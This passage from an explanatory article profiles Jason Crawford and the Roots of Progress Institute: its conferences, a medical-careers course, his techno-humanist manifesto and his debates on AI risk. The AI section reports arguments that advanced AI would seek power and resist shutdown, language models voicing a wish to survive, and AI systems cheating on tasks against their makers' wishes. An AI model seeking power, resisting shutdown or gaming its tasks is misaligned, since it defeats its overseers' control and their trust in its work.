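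RPI planned a third conference for 8 to 11 October 2026, with about 400 guests. By May, *Progress Conference 2026* listed speakers including the Nobel laureates Michael Kremer and John Martinis, Dmitri Dolgov of the self-driving car company Waymo, and the California state senator Scott Wiener. Two of the three series of talks had the same themes as that year's fellowship, and the third was on AI and robotics. The conference's seven partners were the Abundance Institute, the Foresight Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, Human Progress, the Institute for Humane Studies, the Institute for Progress and the magazine Works in Progress. Two of the 2026 fellows work at the Foundation for American Innovation, and past fellows were among the announced speakers, so the fellowship and the conference draw on and strengthen the same network.

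Most of the attendees' accounts that RPI has collected are enthusiastic, as expected given that RPI hosted the event and chose the accounts. Several of the writers are also fellows or speakers. The attendees especially liked the venue and the chance to meet people. Dan Rothschild wrote a thread praising the name badges, which had first names large enough to read from ten feet away. The investor Packy McCormick complained that too many of the talks he wanted to hear were on at the same time.

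At the 2024 conference, Collison said he now saw progress studies less as an academic discipline than as an aesthetic, or "a vibe", according to the blogger Ben Parry. Five years earlier, he and Cowen had called for a new field of research. Jonah Messinger, a physics student and RPI fellow, was glad that it hadn't become one, because he thought a formal discipline would grow rigid and stop bringing together people from different backgrounds. Zachary Karabell, who founded another pro-progress group, wasn't sure whether there was a movement yet or only the wish for one.

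Scott Alexander enjoyed the 2024 conference but wrote in Astral Codex Ten that most of the victories people discussed there had nothing to do with progress studies. People in the solar and self-driving car industries don't know the field exists, he wrote, and the campaign for more housing began before it did. His theory was that all of these grew out of the same Silicon Valley culture. If he is right, a conference can bring successful people together without having done much to make them successful. RPI's claims about its fellows have the same problem.

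He also found that most of the people he talked to worried about AI safety, but most of them supported AI anyway out of "some generic loyalty to Progress". Alexander was partly joking and admitted to feeling some of this himself. It is still a serious criticism of a group that wants to understand progress, since it suggests that some members relied on allegiance rather than argument on a question that worried them. RPI has since given safety more attention by including security and resilience as a theme in both the 2026 fellowship and the plans for that year's conference. This is close to the exchange with risk researchers that Habryka had hoped for in 2019. Arun Rao, who attended in 2024 and 2025, noted in *Inside the Minds Building the Future* that effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong, run the venue.

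The guests seem to disagree more about politics than about technology. The economics blogger Noah Smith thought he might never have attended an event where people's ideas were so close to his own, and said that nearly everyone there was a techno-optimist like him. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who went in 2025, found more political variety than among advocates of "abundance", a related and mostly left-leaning campaign to build more housing, energy and infrastructure. He met libertarians and people on the right as well as Democrats, and found an unusually strong faith in technology in general. The conference therefore seems to be a good place to argue about how to speed up progress, but few guests are likely to doubt that it should go faster.

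### Progress in Medicine

In December 2025, RPI announced its first education program, a summer course on medical careers for high school students. Thirty teenagers, admitted by application, began the course on 15 June 2026. They met online for two hours a day, four days a week, for five weeks, and the program included four days at Stanford University, according to RPI's *Progress in Medicine 2026*. They learned how medicine has made lives longer and less painful, explored careers in research, biotechnology and health policy, and practiced skills such as finding a mentor.

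Crawford's staff designed this program, unlike his 2020 history course, and he wrote that he had previewed the material and envied the students. The program also has a new purpose, which is to use history to interest students in careers that advance progress. RPI calls it a pilot to find out how to do that. In September 2026, RPI was advertising for someone to run operations for its education programs. The first students won't settle on careers for years, and teenagers who volunteer to spend their summer on medicine are already more likely than most to choose it.

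## Crawford's philosophy of progress and his public role

Crawford meant to write a history first, as the empirical foundation for a philosophy he would write afterward. The history, *The Story of Industrial Civilization*, was about the factories, engines, chemicals and infrastructure that keep the modern world running but most people rarely notice. In early 2022 he was going through it chapter by chapter with an online audience and had reached the tenth session, on safety, according to Interintellect's *The Story of Industrial Civilization* (2022).

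In July 2024 Crawford reversed the order. The Roots of Progress' *Announcing The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* explains that the progress movement needed a doctrine too urgently to wait. He took this idea from Mokyr, who uses the term "cultural entrepreneur" for someone who gives a movement a coherent message that all its followers can accept. Crawford planned to publish the draft one essay at a time in his newsletter and through the online publisher Freethink, with 22 essays ending that December. According to the archive of The Roots of Progress, he had published seven by the end of 2024 and the last of 21 on 15 October 2025.

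Crawford acknowledged that writing the manifesto first meant he would not research all the earlier work or answer every objection. He conceded that perhaps none of the ideas were original, and he thought making the full case would take him another decade or so. The essays still include some of the history. They reuse material from his older posts and talks, and the one on safety is mostly history, with 79 notes.

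The book version seems to have a new title. The bookseller Massive Bookshop lists it as *The Progress Manifesto: How Technology and Industry Advance Human Life and Well-Being*, a $29.95 paperback due from MIT Press on 4 May 2027, a little later than the "early 2027" Crawford had expected. The title and date come from the shop, not MIT Press, so either could still change.

### The argument

Techno-humanism starts from human well-being. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, Crawford adopts Steven Pinker's definition of humanism as the goal of maximizing human flourishing, which includes health, freedom, knowledge and love as well as happiness. He adds that people deserve to flourish. On this view, progress is whatever gives people more power to live well, and he describes its history as the growth of human agency, people's ability to choose their goals and reach them.

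This rules out some things that look like progress. Drug companies could sell new medicines sooner if they skipped safety tests, but Crawford doesn't count that as progress, because people want medicines for their health.

Crawford next argues that people should seek mastery over nature. Readers often object that nature is a complex system that nobody can predict or control. In *How to tame a complex system* (2026), he calls this true but irrelevant. People can't control the weather, but they irrigate crops, heat buildings and evacuate cities before a hurricane arrives. They can't predict how germs will evolve, but nearly all germs travel by a few routes, such as food, water and insects, and enough heat kills nearly all of them. Engineers need to know how much a system varies so that they can, for example, build a levee higher than the worst likely flood. This answer works well for hazards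 with a long record, but less well for a new technology, whose range of behavior nobody has yet observed.

Crawford also claims that material progress makes human lives better. He likes to illustrate this with an ordinary morning, and told The Christian Science Monitor in 2021 that people get up from a soft mattress, take a hot shower, eat fresh food from the refrigerator and ride an elevator to an air-conditioned office without thinking about any of it. The manifesto uses the example of Canada, where income per person rose about thirty-fold between 1820 and 2022, from $1,441 to $45,530 after inflation, and *Why happiness is not the best indicator of well-being* discusses whether Canadians are enormously better off. Crawford thinks they are, because he defines well-being as pursuing goals and achieving what one values, and argues that wealth and technology support spiritual values as well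 as physical comfort.

Crawford writes that science, technology and industry are good because they "ultimately promote human well-being and flourishing", not that they are good in themselves. His central claim is therefore about cause and effect, and evidence could in principle count against it. He can also dislike some of what technology produces. In a December 2025 essay, *In defense of slop*, he did not praise the mass of low-quality material that people make with AI, but he defended the falling cost of creating things, which produces the junk and also gives unknown writers a chance to start. That seems right about writing. But a defender of technology could excuse almost any harm as the byproduct of a good process, and "ultimately" does not specify when the benefits have to arrive.

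Other people use the name "techno-humanism" a little differently. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls for a deep scientific understanding of how technology can advance the things people value. Crawford's definition asserts that technology advances those things.

Crawford's ethics are more unusual than his appeal to humanism suggests. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a June 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, editor in chief of Asterisk magazine, he said he was neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He believes each person has their own good, rooted in needs that all humans share, and he calls this "a kind of enlightened egoism". He wants progress because he wants to live in a world that has it, and he wants the same for everyone he cares about. This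 view is hard to reconcile with Pinker's definition, because maximizing human flourishing requires adding up the good of different people, and Crawford denies that there is any such total. It also gives him less to say to someone who would bear the burdens of progress and see few of its benefits.

### Problems, limits and an agenda

Crawford accepts that progress causes harm, and calls his response solutionism. He thinks people should investigate a problem at the first hint of it, measure it, and then prevent or fix it. He distinguishes this from the belief that every problem has a technological solution. For example, driving tests and campaigns against drunk driving made roads safer, as seat belts did. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he follows the writer David Deutsch and expects every solution to create new problems. He then asks whether the new problem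 is a better one to have, and whether people can solve it too.

He gives three histories. In the first, electric light was supposed to reduce fires, but bad wiring at first caused more, so American fire insurers sponsored Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products. One toaster, intended to sell for ten cents, caught fire within six minutes. By 1923 the laboratory had tested more than 35,000 types of appliance. In the second, a 1938 law required American companies to test drugs for safety, but nobody knew exactly how, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent two decades working out details such as how many rats and dogs a study needs.

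The third is the catalytic converter, which cleans car exhaust. Eugene Houdry, who had earlier developed ways of refining oil, demonstrated a catalytic air purifier in 1954. Converters became standard on new American cars in 1975, after engineers found metals that could survive the heat and fumes. By the early 1980s, nitrogen oxide emissions had fallen 76% from their 1960s levels, and hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions had fallen 96%.

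Crawford tells these stories to correct an account in which technology causes problems and then activists and laws solve them. He shows convincingly that the technical work was hard and that few people remember it. But he also reports that government scientists wrote the drug guidelines, and that carmakers began their intense research on exhaust only after clean-air laws required drastic cuts, a decade or more after Houdry's demonstration. Only the Underwriters Laboratories story is mainly about an industry fixing its own problem, and the insurers in that story were losing money.

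He also has to show that progress can continue. Some economists argue that new ideas are getting harder to find, since research takes ever more people to produce the same rate of growth. Crawford replied in his 2020 question session that ideas do run short within a mature field, but that a breakthrough such as penicillin or the web opens a new field full of easy ones. When someone asked whether new fields were also getting harder to find, he called it "the trillion-dollar question" and said he had no answer yet. The growing number of researchers didn't worry him, because a startup also hires more people as its revenue grows. The comparison is weak, since a startup can hire from the rest of the economy but the world has no outside supply of people. By 2025 he was arguing in the manifesto that it is far too early to speak of "peak ideas".

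The last essay, *The Progress Agenda*, sets out what he wants done about regulation, research and culture. He told Collier he wanted faster building permits, more approvals of nuclear power plants, an FDA that makes it easier to develop medicines, and more ways of funding and managing research. While revising the essay for the book in 2026, he added a call for more visas and green cards, including a visa for entrepreneurs.

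On culture, Crawford wants every student to graduate with "industrial literacy", a basic knowledge of how industrial civilization works and what it took to build. He also wants films about inventors, and science fiction set in futures where people would like to live. He believes public attitudes are a major cause of the slowdown in progress over the past 50 years. This belief is the hardest part of his agenda to test, because slower growth could have made people lose faith in technology.

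### Whether more technology makes people happier

In the 2020 session, the head of the Happier Lives Institute objected that further technology may add little to the quality of life if the Easterlin paradox is right. The paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin, is the finding that richer people tend to be happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that a country's average happiness may not rise over the long run as the country gets richer.

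Crawford replied that the paradox had disappeared with more and better data. He cited Pinker and Our World in Data, where he was then a consultant, for evidence that happiness rises with income within countries, between them and over time. He also argued that happiness surveys can't settle the matter. Because emotions are short-term and relative, he reasoned, they reflect "a derivative, not an integral", meaning how fast life is improving rather than how good it has become. He wrote that if people don't feel happier now that their children survive and they no longer do backbreaking farm work, they have forgotten what life was like before.

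The questioner maintained that the long-run version of the paradox still holds in quite a few developed countries, and that happiness surveys give sensible results on nearly every other subject. People report better lives when they are healthier, are in a relationship, or live with less crime and cleaner air. The questioner argued that anyone who rejects the surveys on economic growth has to explain why they work so well on other subjects.

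Crawford's idea that feelings follow the rate of improvement is a partial explanation. If it is right, steady progress produces flat results on happiness surveys even while life gets much better, but more progress at the same speed won't make anyone feel happier than they do today. His examples, the end of smallpox and famine, are overwhelming evidence that past progress was good and that similar progress would be good in poor countries. But they don't answer the objection, which was about what further technology would add and is strongest for people who already have those benefits.

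Crawford conceded part of the point, writing that material progress doesn't make people happier by itself, because more power and more options help only those who choose well. He wasn't sure that people were getting better at choosing as fast as their choices were multiplying. In the manifesto he goes further and defines well-being as achieving what one values, not as a mood, which makes survey answers much less relevant. He then needs another way to tell whether a rich country's latest gains are worth having.

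### Whether faster progress is too dangerous

In the same session, another questioner asked why someone who cares about the distant future should work on economic growth. If new technology could destroy civilization, steering it may matter far more than speeding it up. Steering was also more neglected, since the world spent more than $1 trillion a year on research and development but well under $100 million each on AI safety and on preventing catastrophic biological risks. Crawford wrote an essay in reply, but feedback made him reconsider, and he posted a list of questions instead.

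Crawford had a clearer answer by the time of the Asterisk exchange. Collier suggested that his argument treated progress as something society can only speed up or slow down, when it might be better to push for vaccines against neglected diseases than for tools that people could use to make bioweapons. Crawford agreed that people can and should steer technology, but said it is hard to know in advance which technologies will do harm. Collier had just reread the essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of steering. In it, Bostrom suggested that people might need to build advanced AI faster to defend against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a good example of how badly people predict the future. He wanted detailed proposals for particular fields, because he thought that without them, calls to steer technology quickly become calls to slow or stop it.

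Collier answered that much of the work is already specific and has little to do with regulation. Kevin Esvelt's projects, for example, include securing machines that make DNA, monitoring wastewater for viruses, and using ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. Crawford supports all of this, so he and Collier nearly agreed on biology.

They still disagreed about how to treat uncertainty. Crawford said that people in the progress movement often refuse to put a probability on a catastrophe when too much is unknown. Collier distrusts such numbers too, but she thought it was a very strong claim to say that nobody can know anything useful about the risks of AI over the next few decades. Collier's position is more convincing here. Crawford opposed licenses for chips or training runs, and any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, because he thought such rules could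 slow or halt progress. To judge that the rules would do more harm than good, he needs at least a rough idea of how much danger they would prevent. His stronger argument is that regulators also make mistakes. Collier agreed that the United States had regulated nuclear power far too heavily, though she thought competent agencies had been good for aviation.

### Artificial intelligence

Crawford (2023) examined the argument that an advanced AI would seek power whatever goal people gave it, because money and control help with almost any goal and a machine can't reach its goal after someone switches it off. He dismissed the reply that AI is "just software", but found no strong evidence for the argument in the research. Language models that say they want to survive may only be imitating the human text they learned from. In an OpenAI game of hide-and-seek, AI players learned to lock up useful objects,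 but only after their opponents had forced them to. He concluded that dangerous power-seeking would require extreme pressure to optimize, which no company has an economic reason to apply, and that a trained professional, perhaps even a careful amateur, could use AI safely. The point about incentives is weaker than he suggests, because he also wrote that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody designs them to, and that many AI systems had found ways to cheat on their tasks against their makers' wishes. The essay also predates capable AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps. Crawford noted that ChatGPT had no goals in this sense but that future systems probably would.

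Crawford treats safety as part of building AI well. In 2024 he compared METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to Underwriters Laboratories. His January 2026 essay *No silver bullet* describes how hydrants, alarms, building codes and better wiring together ended the great city fires, and argues that AI will become safe in the same gradual way. He criticizes AI safety researchers who reject any measure that wouldn't stop the most powerful AI imaginable. Partial measures are worth having, but cities burned many times while people learned to protect them, and Crawford acknowledges that an AI disaster might be too severe to learn from. That risk is the main reason the researchers he criticizes want more certainty.

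Crawford became an enthusiastic user of AI in 2026. In March, after six weeks with the coding tool Claude Code, he wrote in *As we may vibe* (2026) that he could keep three or four agents working at once and had built a to-do app and an arithmetic game for his daughter. He thought it was now obvious that AI would change the world, and expected its effects to spread from software to law, accounting and consulting. In June he explained that he uses AI for research and fact-checking but never to draft his essays, because he found its prose generic and wants to be responsible for every word published under his name. His newsletter, The Roots of Progress, now has a section called "Intelligence Age". He also uses that phrase in the manifesto's chapter *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, where he says people in that age will do anything they want.

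### Audience and role as a spokesman

Crawford counted well over 55,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2025, up 68% in a year, which implies about 33,000 at the end of 2024. He also had more than 40,000 followers on Twitter. The subscriber figure includes people who pay nothing and may rarely open an email. The eleven manifesto essays he published from late April 2025 onward drew between 26 and 117 likes each on the newsletter's site. These counts suggest that the committed audience is much smaller than the mailing list, although likes are a poor measure of readership and Freethink also published the series.

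The BBC and Vox have interviewed Crawford as a spokesman for the progress movement, according to his Freethink biography. The BBC published an article about the movement in 2022, and Vox named him to its Future Perfect 50 list, along with the philosopher Will MacAskill and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. He has written for MIT Technology Review and given guest lectures at MIT. In November 2025 he took part in a Harvard event that brought together people with opposing views of AI, which the Berkman Klein Center called "AI Triad: A Dialogue Across Differences".

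In February 2026 Crawford spoke at the Festival of Progressive Abundance, a conference for the political left. In his talk, published as *Progress for progressives*, he argued that the left had once championed science, technology and growth, citing Theodore Roosevelt's Panama Canal, Franklin Roosevelt's dams and Kennedy's Moon program. He thought the left had made a serious mistake in the 1960s and 1970s, when it turned against growth itself instead of only against pollution and war. He praised the American right for supporting nuclear power, supersonic flight and AI, but criticized it for fighting vaccines, cutting research funds, disrupting immigration and imposing tariffs. He wants both parties to compete to be the party of abundance, and said he might write a similar message to the right.

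Crawford's role as spokesman is difficult because the movement's members disagree so much. He told Collier that they include libertarians, left-leaning advocates of building more, and conservatives who want a more dynamic America, and that he wouldn't want them to have a strongly unified agenda. Yet he began the manifesto a month later because he thought they needed a common doctrine. He has tried to reconcile these positions by presenting the book as his personal view, for which neither RPI nor its fellows are responsible, and by saying that he expects many of them to disagree with parts of it.
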